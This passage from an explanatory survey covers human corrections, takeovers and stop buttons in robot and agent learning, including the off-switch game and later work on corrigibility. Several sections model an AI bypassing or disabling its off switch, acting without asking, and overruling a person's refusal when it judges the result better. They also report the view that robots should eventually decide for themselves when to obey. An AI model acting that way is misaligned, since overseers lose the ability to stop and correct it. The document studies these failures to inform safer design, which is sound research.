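In the warehouse example, the robot treats its earlier trips to aisle four as approved because nobody stopped them. Some robot learning methods also count every action that nobody corrects as good.

People stay silent for other reasons too. In *MILE* (2025), a method for learning from interventions, Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that people step in only if their own action seems considerably better than what they expect the robot to do. The margin depends on how much effort it takes to intervene. A manager might let a bad trip continue because she expects the robot to turn at the next aisle, or because the button is at the other end of the building.

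*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's corrections match a robot's failures. Sixty people each watched a robot arm place shapes into holes of the same colour in 64 trials, and could take hold of the arm and guide it whenever they wanted. Without help, the robot would have succeeded in 25% of trials for half the participants and 75% for the other half. Participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them extra money, but the researchers had planned its movements in advance.

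According to Wang and colleagues, people missed 11.3% of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one. They made unneeded corrections in 2.0% of cases with the poor robot and 9.8% with the good one. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought people would distrust the poor robot. They suggest that people expect more of a good robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but give a poor one the benefit of the doubt.

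However, the figures for missed corrections are probably mislabeled. The poor robot was due to fail in 48 of the 64 trials. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures, they would have left five or six uncorrected, about a quarter of the trials they left alone. Yet the paper gives that share as 4.1%. The numbers agree if the two labels are swapped. People would then have missed 4.1% of the needed corrections with the poor robot and 7.1% with the good one. Of the trials they left alone, 11.3% with the poor robot and 2.8% with the good one would have been due to fail. The swap would reverse the finding about which robot's failures people miss more often.

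On either reading, silence was better evidence of success with the good robot than with the poor one. Of the trials in which people did not intervene, at most about 3% were due to fail with the good robot, compared with at least 11% with the poor one. Wang and colleagues instead advise researchers to rely less on silence when a robot is highly competent, but this advice depends on the labels as printed.

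Silence was informative in this experiment, since the poorly performing robot was due to fail in 75% of all trials but in a much smaller share of the trials where people didn't intervene. However, the participants were standing beside the arm with nothing else to do and a reason to want it to succeed. A manager running a whole warehouse will miss much more, and her silence about a trip she didn't see is not evidence.

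People using coding agents often wait until the agent has finished to object. Baumann and colleagues found that users interrupted Claude Code in 3.5% to 5.2% of its turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote, but pushed back in roughly 46% of their prompts. An agent that assumed users approved of every turn they didn't interrupt would often be wrong.

Interruption rates also vary with experience. Anthropic found that new users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. New users more often approve each action beforehand, so they have less need to interrupt. But people may approve an action without examining it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers often approved at least one kind of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

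People also differ in how they supervise. Huq and colleagues grouped their 20 participants by how often they stepped in, how much they did themselves, when they did it and whether they handed control back:

- Hands-off users left the agent to finish and never intervened in the recorded tasks.
- Hands-on users stepped in often and did many steps themselves, alternating with the agent.
- Collaborative users stepped in selectively, usually earlier in the task, and consistently returned control.
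- Takeover users stepped in rarely and late, and then tended to keep control.

A hands-off user's silence is weak evidence, because that person may stay silent whatever the agent does. A takeover user may intervene only because they want to finish the job themselves. Twenty people are too few to establish four general types, but an agent could still estimate how often its own user steps in and weigh that person's silence accordingly.

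### What the timing adds

The timing of an intervention is another clue to its cause, but the fault may lie earlier than the robot's last action. *Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when progress stalls. It also found that the ratio of the chosen action's value to that of the best available action was almost the same whether or not people stepped in. Attributing an intervention to the robot's latest movement would therefore often be wrong.

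Timing also reflects what people expect of the robot. In the 2025 experiment with the coloured shapes, when the arm's motion made its target easy to read, people stepped in with 16% of the path remaining when working with the good robot and only 4% with the poor one. A late correction can therefore come from someone who noticed the problem early but waited to see whether the robot would recover.

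Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether a robot could use timing to infer the right hole for a shape. They had 3,585 corrections from 120 people doing the same kind of task. Their model first learned how likely a person was to step in at each moment, given the robot's planned path and the correct hole. It used seven features of the motion, including how directly the arm was heading for that hole. The researchers then applied Bayes' rule in the other direction. If every hole is equally likely beforehand,

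P(hole | time of correction, path) ∝ P(time of correction | hole, path).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". If people would often step in at that moment when a particular hole was the right one, that hole becomes more likely. The researchers combined this estimate with another based on where the person grasped the arm and which way they first pushed it.

Combining the estimate from timing with the one from position and direction worked better than using either alone for corrections in the first 90% of the robot's path. When Wang and colleagues included the last corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse. Timing also didn't help once the person had let go of the arm, since people usually released it close to the right hole. Timing is mainly useful for letting a robot respond while somebody is still moving the arm.

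In a follow-up, *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026) used 876 of the corrections to separate what the robot's behaviour before a stop reveals from what the correction reveals. For one model, they assumed that the behaviour looked worse to the person at each moment leading up to the intervention. For another, they assumed that the person's correction was better than what the robot would have done next. The first model forecast the time of the intervention more accurately, with an average error of 0.94 seconds against 1.18 for the second in one set of comparisons, but the second was better at identifying the right hole.

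A model that used both kinds of information did well on both tasks, including with people whose corrections it had not seen in training. But it was not significantly better than the best single model on either task. Wang and Fitzgerald also tested all the models on recorded data, without using them to control a robot.

Predicting interventions is harder on the web. Huq and colleagues trained several models to predict whether a user would intervene at each step. Their best model was right 85.3% of the time, but interventions were so rare that a rule that always predicted no intervention was right just as often. Unlike the rule, the trained model correctly predicted some interventions.

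None of these experiments tests whether timing can separate the four reasons. In the coloured-shape studies, people needed to correct the robot only when it was about to put a shape in the wrong place. Still, an agent error should often stall the robot's progress, while phone calls and visitors arrive regardless of how well the robot is doing. A wrong objective may not cause a stall either, since the robot at the fire exit makes excellent progress as measured by its objective. A press during steady progress is therefore some evidence against an agent error, but does little to separate the other three reasons.

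### When to ask

The person who pressed stop usually knows why, so the robot can ask them. It should stop before asking, because a delay could endanger a visitor in its path. Coding agents currently seldom ask. Baumann and colleagues found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

Asking about every stop would be a nuisance, so the robot needs a way to tell when a question is worthwhile. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, base the decision on how ambiguous the situation is, how much harm a wrong action would do and how much trouble the question causes the person. They define the value of a question as

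(expected value of the best action after hearing the answer) − (expected value of the best action now).

The agent asks the person a question if this value exceeds the burden on them. Dong and colleagues tried the rule in two guessing games (one about animals and one about medical conditions), flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and burden level.

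Under this rule, uncertainty alone is not a reason to ask. If the robot cannot tell whether the manager has changed her mind or gave it the wrong objective, but would wait for new instructions in both cases, her answer would not change what it does next. Her answer would still affect what the robot should learn, because a change of mind means its old objective was right at the time, whereas a wrong objective means it may have been doing harm for weeks.

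*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) adds the possibility that the agent acts first and the person corrects it afterwards. It treats the exchange as an assistance game in which questions, answers and corrections all carry a penalty. In simulated household tasks, the paper's agent satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, the agent found that asking first often brought no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models were worse at judging when to ask, and generally asked less often when the researchers had them reason for longer.

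Language models played the users in these tests, and the questions were about unclear requests rather than stops, but the same reasoning applies to a robot that has just halted. If it assumes that it misread a label and takes the box to another shelf, the manager can easily send it back. But it should check before assuming that the visitor has gone and driving on, because a correction may come too late. It should also ask before drawing a lasting lesson from the stop, because a wrong lesson may spoil many later trips before anyone notices.

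Many people would welcome such questions at the right moment. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when its instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to check before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. The wording may also matter. Many developers approve actions without close review, so "Shall I continue?" could easily get an automatic yes. It would be better to ask whether the problem is the box, the destination or somebody in the way, and to leave room for another answer.

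Sometimes nobody will reply, for instance because the bystander who pressed the button has left. The robot can then stay where it is, if that is safe, and record the reason as unknown. It should not count the press as evidence that it had the wrong shelf until somebody who knows what happened confirms it.

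## Correcting a mistake and handing control back

Suppose the warehouse robot has misread a smudged label and is taking a box to aisle six instead of aisle four. This is an agent error, so nobody needs to change the objective. If the manager shuts the robot down, she prevents one wrong delivery, but the other boxes stay on the dock and the robot will misread the next smudged label when she restarts it. She would do better to steer it to aisle four, let it carry on, and have it learn to read such labels.

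A takeover also gives the robot more information than a stop, because it shows what the person would have done instead. A robot that excludes stops from its learning, as in safe interruptibility, can still learn from that demonstration. Shutdown is still better if the manager cannot control the robot well enough to repair the situation, or if she suspects the fault affects everything it does.

### Learning from takeovers

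Methods for learning from takeovers grew out of imitation learning, in which engineers train a policy to copy an expert's demonstrations. A small mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covered, where it is likely to make more. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as T²ε mistakes in a task of T steps. With an error rate of 0.1% and 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with 0.1 if errors did not compound.

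Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), lets the robot get into these situations. An expert then gives the right action for each one, and the engineers add them to all the earlier data and retrain the policy. After enough rounds, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided an expert could recover quickly from any single mistake.

People find it hard to supply those answers while the robot is moving. A driver whose steering wheel has no effect, or works only part of the time, gets poor feedback from the car and may begin to steer differently. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, therefore let the person decide who is in control (HG stands for "human-gated"):

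1. The robot acts under its current policy while a person watches.
2. The person takes over on judging that the robot has entered an unsafe situation.
3. The person guides it back to a safe one, with sole control throughout, and then hands control back.
4. The engineers add the person's actions to the training data and leave out the robot's.
5. They retrain the policy, and the robot tries again.

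Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars. The driver took over by turning the wheel and handed control back by pressing a button. In simulation, the car learned faster and more steadily than with DAgger. The researchers warn that the method does not suit tasks in which a person cannot spot danger and react quickly.

The same procedure works on much more complex robots. *I3L* (Ai, Luey and colleagues, 2026) applied it to eight tasks, including boxing books and making popcorn, with four rounds of 25 runs for each. Average success rose from 25.6% to 93.9%, whereas 100 extra full demonstrations raised it only to 58.3%. The time each run spent under human control fell by 72% from the first round to the last. In two simulated tasks, success was also 3.6 and 10 percentage points higher with four rounds than with a single batch of 100 runs, because people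 could correct the mistakes that the updated policy still made.

### What silence tells the robot

Ai and colleagues also tried training on everything the robot did, including actions nobody had corrected. In a simulated task with a fridge, this worked almost as well as training on only the corrections and original demonstrations (88% against 90%). In a task with strawberries, success fell from 53.2% before any corrections to 10.8%, probably because the robot had learned to copy its own mistakes. The usual method reached 92.8%.

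*MILE* uses the uncorrected stretches without assuming that the person approved of them. Its model of when a person steps in is

P(intervene) = Φ(value of the person's action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

The second term is the person's expectation, since they have to decide before seeing what the robot will do. The effort of intervening is c. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability. Zero gives 50%, and larger numbers give higher probabilities.

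Suppose the manager's own route for a box is worth 10 points. She loses 3 points by intervening if the controls are across the building, or 1 point if she carries them with her.

| Expected value of the robot's route | Gap | Chance she intervenes, c = 3 | Chance she intervenes, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 8 | 2 | 16% | 84% |
| 5 | 5 | 98% | Over 99.9% |

When the controls are across the building, she lets a route two points worse than hers pass 84% of the time. The robot can infer from her silence only that the gap was probably below 3 points, so it should not conclude that its route was as good as hers. If she carries the controls, her silence is much better evidence that it was.

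*MILE* trains one neural network as the robot's policy and another to represent what the person expects the robot to do. It adjusts them to predict when the person intervenes and what they do. In one test, a real robot arm reached 80% success at fitting a block through a hole after four rounds of three runs each. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network. However, the model assumes that people know what the robot is likely to do, and it accounts for only the current moment.

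### How good the corrections are

*Q-OIL* found that people tend to step in when progress stalls, which is hard to reconcile with a model that treats each moment separately. The researchers built an alternative that predicts an intervention when the robot's situation has improved too little over its last few steps. On data not used to fit it, this model correctly predicted 61% of interventions, compared with 45% for a rule based on how bad the robot's latest action was, which is broadly similar to *MILE*'s. But people intervened in only 17.5% of the cases where the new model predicted they would, so the timing is still hard to forecast.

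The corrections were noisy. The researchers used a separately trained reference policy to estimate the value of each action, and the person's action scored higher than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. In 30.1% of the stretches under human control, the robot ended up further from its goal. The corrective actions implied a path to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations.

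These figures may make people look worse than they are. Participants worked from two camera views with a simplified controller, and some tried a different solution from the robot's, such as grasping an object from the other side. The reference policy may have rated these alternatives too low. Still, all eight participants had controlled robots remotely before, so inexperience does not explain the result.

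*ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found a similar problem. At the start of each takeover, even skilled operators hesitated or pulled the robot's hand back while they adjusted to its position. When the robot copied all the corrections, as in HG-DAgger, it did worse than before and often hesitated too. *ROVE* instead trained the robot to favour the actions that led to good results, and kept the adjustment period separate from the real recovery. Over three rounds, success rose from 45.0% to 80.0% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

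Ai and colleagues, by contrast, got their best results by simply copying corrections. This may be partly because they compared learning methods only in simulation, where a person chose when to step in but a motion-planning program made the corrections. Copying works well if the corrections are competent. Their real robots also learned well from human corrections, with at least 92% success on every task, but the operators' controls followed the robot's arms and so were already in position when the operators took over. The quality of the controls may therefore matter as much as the learning method.

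### Using corrections as soft guidance

*Q-OIL* treats a correction as a hint about what to try. The robot learns mainly from a reward for completing the task, plus a small bonus for each action a person took during a takeover. It therefore explores what people showed it but can drop a correction that turns out badly. It also copies the corrections directly, though with a low weight.

The bonus can give the robot a reason to make mistakes, much as an agent with the wrong scoring has a reason to cause its own shutdown. Suppose the robot bumps a shelf, the manager takes over, and her correction earns a bonus of 0.5. A learner normally passes value back from each step to the one before, so with a discount of 0.9, bumping the shelf would gain 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

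*Q-OIL* prevents this with two critics, which are learned estimates of the reward that will follow an action:

- Task critic: task reward + γ × the task critic's value for the next step
- Optimistic critic: task reward + bonus + γ × the task critic's value for the next step

The robot uses the optimistic critic to choose its actions. Because both critics take the value of the next step from the task critic, which contains no bonuses, the manager's correction gains 0.5 and the bump before it gains nothing. With a single critic, performance fell as the bonus increased. As the robot improves and people step in less often, the bonus loses its influence.

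On three tasks with a real robot arm, the researchers report success rates 10% to 50% higher than with other methods, with almost 30% less human effort. On two harder tasks with two arms, the robot poured coffee beans successfully in 70% of tests, compared with 30% for the best alternative, and put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket in 50%, compared with 0%. But the three single-arm tests used only one supervisor, so they show little about how well the method works with different supervisors.

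### Correcting before the mistake

An operator who sees only the robot's current movement often steps in after something has gone wrong, so the correction begins with recovering from the error. A robot that copies many such corrections may learn to back off and try again even when nothing is wrong. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) give the operator a headset that shows the robot's planned movement as coloured trails in the room. The preview covers the next 1.5 seconds and updates every half second. If the plan looks wrong, the operator holds down a trigger and steers the robot. The headset keeps showing what the robot would do from its current position, and the operator releases the trigger once that looks acceptable.

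Training pairs each plan the operator rejects with the movement the robot actually made from the same position, and makes the policy favour that movement over the rejected plan. With five correction runs for each condition, average success was 70.3% for a policy trained only on the tasks and 76.9% for a larger pretrained model, compared with 44.0% and 57.8% for HG-DAgger without the preview.

The preview alone did not account for this gain. When Jiang and colleagues trained the robot only to copy the corrections, the preview raised success on two tasks, made no difference on a third and lowered it from 48% to 40% on the fourth, but it reduced needless recoveries from 214 to 21 over 120 successful runs of each kind. With training on pairs, the preview raised success on all four tasks. However, mixing previewed and ordinary corrections reduced success with paired training to between 0% and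 20%. A designer using this method would have to be careful about how people collect the corrections.

The method also assumes that an operator who keeps control is rejecting the robot's current plan. That would be wrong for the takeover users in Huq and colleagues' study, who tended to keep control once they had it. And a 1.5-second preview shows a hand about to miss a carrot, but it would not reveal a misread label until the robot turned into the wrong aisle.

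### Jumps when control changes hands

Suppose a robot hand is gripping a drill with its fingers bent 60 degrees, while the operator's hand is relaxed, with the fingers bent 10 degrees. If the robot starts copying the operator's hand at takeover, it will open its fingers and drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hand-in-the-Loop* that this kind of direct switching often made a robot drop its tool or release a drill's trigger. The jump appears in the logs as a sudden change in the command at takeover. The robot may be unable to recover the object in that run, even though the operator did nothing wrong.

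A common solution is to copy only the operator's movement since the takeover:

robot's command = robot's position at takeover + (operator's position now − operator's position at takeover).

If the operator bends a finger by another 5 degrees, a robot finger bent at 60 degrees moves to 65. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) and *EgoWild2Dex* (2026) both use versions of this rule for robot hands. Li and colleagues found that it could drift during fast movements and leave the fingers in awkward positions. Their method follows the change in the operator's fingertips while protecting the grip and keeping the fingers from colliding. In one task, it reduced the average jump by 99.8% compared with direct switching.

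They also let the operator add small adjustments while the robot's policy stayed in control. Policies trained on an hour of these adjustments generally did better than those trained on an hour of full takeovers, perhaps because the corrected movements were closer to what the robot would do by itself.

Handing control back carries a similar risk, because the robot may still have a plan it made before the correction. Ai and colleagues' single-armed robot discards its old plans and holds still until it has made a new plan from its current position. It also waits half a second after the operator lets go, so that a brief loss of contact doesn't return control. With Jiang and colleagues' preview, the robot can resume at once because the operator has already seen what it will do.

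Some of these precautions would be dangerous in an emergency. On Ai and colleagues' two-armed robot, control passes gradually from the policy to the person over two seconds, so after one second the policy still contributes half of each command. The gradual transition keeps the arms steady during a correction, but the robot must stop immediately if a visitor is in its path. A robot with this kind of takeover therefore needs a separate stop that skips the transition.

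### When the problem outlasts the correction

A smooth handover does not undo what the robot did earlier. If it had already taken twelve boxes to the wrong aisle when the manager noticed, correcting the thirteenth leaves the first twelve where they are. The robot may now behave perfectly, so watching it will not reveal its earlier mistakes. The manager has to compare the shelves with the delivery records, and the robot needs a log of its actions so that somebody can trace the boxes. Undoing the deliveries is a separate task, and some damage, such as a broken box, cannot be undone.

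The success rates above show that robots can learn to avoid a mistake, but they do not measure whether robots can clean up after one. In the real-robot tests of *Q-OIL*, for example, the supervisor put the objects back by hand between runs.

A correction also fails to last if the objective was wrong all along. The manager clears the fire exit and hands control back, and an hour later there are boxes in front of it again. The robot is scoring well on its objective, and each correction lowers its score. Sometimes a robot needs repeated correction because it is slow to learn. Ai and colleagues' robot was failing at its own task and still needed frequent help with lifting a basket in the fourth round, possibly because it had to coordinate both grippers with the rest of its body.

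The robot's later behavior depends on how it learns. If it copies the corrections, it may avoid this door but block another, because it hasn't learned to keep exits clear. If it learns as in *Q-OIL*, the bonus loses its influence as the manager intervenes less often, and the reward for boxes per hour leads the robot to block the same door again. The task critic would also rate her corrections as poor, because it relies on the same faulty reward. Before a designer dismisses such corrections as noise, somebody should check whether they lower the score in the same place every time.

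## Stopping an agent whose objective may be wrong

Suppose a warehouse robot is rewarded for boxes moved per hour, and a manager corrects it for blocking a fire exit. If the robot trusts its reward completely, it will treat the correction as bad advice. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al.) models a robot that is unsure what the person wants, and shows when that robot does better by not disabling its off switch.

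### The off-switch game

The robot has a plan, and U is the plan's value to the person compared with doing nothing. The person knows U, but the robot knows only how likely each value is. The robot moves first and has three options:

- Act: it carries out the plan at once and bypasses the button, which gives the person U.
- Switch off: it does nothing, which gives the person 0.
- Wait: it announces the plan and lets the person decide. She gets 0 if she presses stop and U if she does not.

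The robot scores whatever the person gets, so the two share a goal and differ only in what they know.

Suppose the warehouse robot could save time by stacking boxes beside a side door. The plan is worth +10 to the manager if nobody needs the door and −8 if it is a fire exit. The robot estimates a 60% chance that nobody needs the door and a 40% chance that it is a fire exit. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits for the manager to decide, she allows a good plan and switches the robot off to stop a bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Waiting is worth 3.2 more than acting because it avoids the average loss from blocking a fire exit (0.4 × 8).

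The same reasoning works for any set of probabilities. A rational person, in this model, allows the plan if U is at least zero and presses stop otherwise. Waiting therefore yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which mathematicians write as max(U, 0). A robot that does not wait has to choose between acting and switching off before it knows U, so the best it can expect is the larger of E[U] and 0, where E means the average over the robot's probabilities. The incentive to wait is the difference:

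Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0).

Δ is never negative. Whatever the value of U, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0, so its average is at least as large as both E[U] and 0. If the robot thinks the plan might be good and might be bad, Δ is positive and waiting is better than any other choice. The robot also has no reason to switch itself off, unlike agents that gain by causing a stop.

Who or what controls the button matters. Suppose a faulty circuit cuts the robot's power half the time, whatever the plan is worth. Leaving it in place is worth half of 2.8, or 1.4, so the robot would do better to bypass it. The manager's decision to press the button is different because it depends on U.

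A robot that is certain of its objective, such as one that never doubts its reward for boxes per hour, can learn nothing about that objective from a person's decision to stop it. If it is sure that its plan is worth +10, it expects acting and waiting for her decision to be equally good as long as she never makes a mistake. If there is any chance that she will press stop by mistake, it expects acting to be better.

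### When the person makes mistakes

Now let the manager choose wrongly with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. She allows a good plan with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 8 × e = 6 − 9.2e.

Waiting for the manager is worth more than the 2.8 the robot gets by acting as long as her error rate, e, is below 3.2/9.2, or about 0.35. A manager who is wrong a quarter of the time still improves on the robot's own judgement. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 2.3 and the robot does better to act.

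*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) gives a general version that allows any probabilities for U and separate error rates for good and bad plans. It shows how quickly the robot's tolerance for mistakes falls as confidence rises. The table keeps the values of +10 and −8 and changes only the probability that the plan is good.

| Chance that the plan is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting, no mistakes | Error rate at which the robot stops waiting |
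|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.8 | 6 | 35% |
| 90% | 8.2 | 9 | 8.2% |
| 99% | 9.82 | 9.9 | 0.8% |

People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the person allows the plan with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means more random choices. With β = 4, the manager would wrongly stop the good plan about 8% of the time and wrongly allow the bad one about 12% of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.2, still well above 2.8.

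They also derive a formula for a robot whose beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ²:

Δ = σ² × S − |μ| × C.

S is the average rate at which the person becomes more likely to allow the plan as U rises, and C is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her choices depend on U. The second is what it would lose if she overruled it at random, like the faulty circuit. The robot benefits from waiting when it is unsure of the plan's value and the person's decision depends on that value.

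Making the robot as unsure as possible would cause it to ignore good evidence about what people want and propose worse plans. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched its evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more plans to choose from.

### What the result needs

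The robot must track its own uncertainty, which many learning systems don't do. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) simulated a person who states 30 preferences, some of them mistaken, and a robot that uses them to estimate what the person values. In 1,000 simulations, a robot that kept only its best estimate never let the person decide. Robots that also tracked how far the estimate might be off sometimes let the person decide. Benavoli and colleagues liken the first robot to an ordinary neural network and advise designers to use methods that measure uncertainty.

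The person's choice must also carry enough information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that an AI that knows something a person does not may do better by not waiting for her decision, even if she is perfectly rational. In their example, an AI has code for deleting some files. The person knows which of two operating system versions she has, and the AI knows which version the code works with. The four combinations of installed and compatible version are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

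| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits for approval, the human should refuse when she has the old version and agree when she has the new one, which gives an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code, while she answers as before. The AI then sometimes acts without asking, even though neither of them has made a mistake and both want the same thing.

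Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is among the best policies if the AI has no relevant information that the person lacks. Less intuitively, in cases between that one and its opposite, giving the person more information can make the AI wait less often. This problem disappears if the AI can tell her everything it has observed. In the file example, she would then agree only when the code matched her system, for an average of 2. A warehouse robot that announces a plan should therefore also report what it has noticed about the door.

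The robot will also wait only if interrupting the manager does little harm. If an interruption lowers her payoff by more than 3.2, the robot that is 60% sure will act without waiting. For the robot that is 99% sure, the threshold is 0.08. Benavoli and colleagues prove that when communication lowers the payoff, a robot with no uncertainty never waits, even for a rational person.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that the button must be the only source of information about the objective. Suppose the robot can find out for certain whether the door is a fire exit by checking the building plans, which reduces the payoff by 0.5. If the manager is wrong 10% of the time, waiting for her is worth 5.08, while disabling the button, checking the plans and then deciding is worth 5.5. Better information makes this robot more useful, but it also removes the robot's reason to keep the button working.

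The off-switch game also lasts only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a 2022 post by Freedman and Gleave, points out that in a game with more rounds, a robot that is switched off loses the chance to act and learn in the later ones. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is an early form of the assistance game.) Later models allow longer interactions. One of them, *The Oversight Game* (2025), contains the off-switch game as a special case.

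### When disobedience serves the person better

A robot that always obeys people will repeat their mistakes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies this problem with orders of every kind. In the paper's model, a person orders an action at each step, and the robot can follow the order or do something else. The robot knows the features of each action, such as its speed and the risk of breaking a box, but has to learn from the orders how much the person cares about each feature.

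For example, the manager has sent fragile boxes to the low shelves fifty times and then mistakenly orders one to the top shelf. An obedient robot puts it there, but one that has learned from the earlier orders may realise she would prefer a low shelf.

Milli and colleagues compare the average value of the action the robot takes with that of the action the person ordered. They prove that a robot that learns optimally and acts on its average estimate never does worse, on average, than an obedient one. Complete obedience is the best policy only if the person never makes a mistake. In their simulations, the robot's advantage over an obedient one grew over time, and it obeyed less, until it followed only the orders that were best for the person. The advantage was eventually largest with the least reliable people, but the robot also learned more slowly from them.

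These results depend on the robot considering the right features. When Milli and colleagues left out some features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that always obeys. A robot that has no feature for blocked doors could easily mistake the manager's orders at the fire exit for errors. Adding irrelevant features did less harm. It made the robot more obedient, but the robot still did better in the end than one that always obeys. Milli and colleagues therefore advise designers to include too many features rather than too few, although no list is sure to be complete.

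Milli and colleagues also devised a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and, for each one, works out which preferences would make that order most likely. If its features are right, the action that best fits those preferences should nearly always be the one the person ordered. If the two often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and worsened them only slightly when none were. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now designers should err on the side of obedience.

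A robot usually has less reason to disobey a stop than other orders. A manager who wrongly sends a fragile box to the top shelf may break it, but if she stops the robot by mistake, she can often just restart it. Designers can also make a robot more willing to accept stops by making them easy to undo. If a mistaken stop loses 1 through delay instead of the whole 10, the robot that is 99% sure of its plan will wait for a manager who is wrong up to about 7.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% before.

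### Why waiting is not guaranteed

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that the off-switch game cannot guarantee that an AI will let people stop it. In Neth's example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so there is a 90% chance she would want it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right.

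But Alice might lie or deceive herself, or Rob might mishear her. If her answer is misleading with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so Rob does better to book without asking once e exceeds about 1.2%. Neth adds that for any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident robot will not wait.

The figure of 1.2% applies if Alice is as likely to give a wrong answer about a hotel she hates as about one she barely minds. If her mistakes instead follow the pattern Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume, with β = 5, she is wrong about 6% of the time, but mostly when little is at stake. Asking is then worth about 40.2, so Rob still asks. The incentive to wait therefore depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Hesitation over a close decision does little to weaken it, but a misheard word or a lie can weaken it more, because these can be just as likely when the stakes are high.

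Waiting for Alice's answer is also different from obeying it. If her answer is misleading 2% of the time, obeying it is worth slightly less than 40. But if Rob can hear her answer and then do as it likes, it will book the hotel even if she refuses. Only about 16% of refusals would be mistakes, but booking is worth 45 on average if she really wants the hotel and −5 on average if she does not. Booking after a refusal is still worth about 2.8, compared with 0 for doing nothing. Hearing the answer still does Rob no harm, but Alice has lost control. A stop button that only sends the robot a message has the same weakness.

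Neth accepts that Rob can reasonably overrule a refusal when booking still has the better expected result for Alice, if his initial probabilities are sensible. But the game was meant to spare designers from having to state the objective correctly, and the right initial probabilities may be just as hard to specify. In Neth's example, a robot is confident in a plan to stop climate change that would also turn the sky permanently orange. If it thinks people might mislead it about their wishes, it may go ahead without asking.

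Neth also argues that an AI may not value information. The mathematician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision worse on average, but his proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcome may refuse free information, because evidence is sometimes misleading. An agent that doubts its ability to update correctly may also refuse it. Such doubts would be reasonable, since exact Bayesian updating takes too much computation in many realistic problems.

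Neth argues that even if these failures are rare, a single one could be irreversible, and people mislead others about their preferences too often for designers to ignore the possibility. This shows that a robot is not guaranteed to wait, though it does not tell us how often a real system would refuse. Designers should therefore prefer a mechanism for halting the robot that does not depend on how confident it is in its plan. Thornley's proposal for agents with no preference about the length of a run is one candidate, but it does not help a robot find out that its objective is wrong.

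### Reading a stop as a choice

After a person presses a robot's stop button, the robot can still learn from the press. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat everything a person does to guide a robot as a choice among options. With a stop button, the options are to press it or to do nothing. The robot translates each option into a course of events that it can score. If the person presses the button, the robot follows its route up to that moment and then stands still. If the person does nothing, it completes the route. The press is evidence that the person prefers the first course to the second.

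People do not always choose the better option, so Jeon and colleagues use probabilities:

P(press | objective) = exp(b × V_stop) / [exp(b × V_stop) + exp(b × V_continue)].

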